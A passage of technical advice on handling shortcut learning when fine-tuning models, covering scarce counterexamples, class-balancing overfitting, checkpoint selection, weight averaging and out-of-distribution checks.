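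**The data contain no counterexamples, or only two or three.** Longer training is then unlikely to help, because there are too few counterexamples to correct the shortcut. The first thing to try is adding counterexamples or varying the cue, as Lin and colleagues did with the card values, after which the advice for data with counterexamples applies. If that is impossible, the next best option is to compare checkpoints, including those from the first few hundred steps, on one part of a diagnostic set and use the break-even weight to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained weights is also worth trying then.

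Class balancing can cause training to repeat a few counterexamples to the shortcut many times. In this case, it helps to track accuracy on both those counterexamples and similar ones held out of training. If accuracy is near 100% on the training counterexamples but falling on the held-out ones, the options are to return to the checkpoint before the fall or retrain with less repetition. Average accuracy may not reveal the problem, so the validation set needs group labels even if training doesn't use them.

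If nobody knows which shortcut to look for, no count is possible, and the last checkpoint of a run of ordinary length is a reasonable default. It is better to check that checkpoint with several unrelated out-of-distribution tests than with one.
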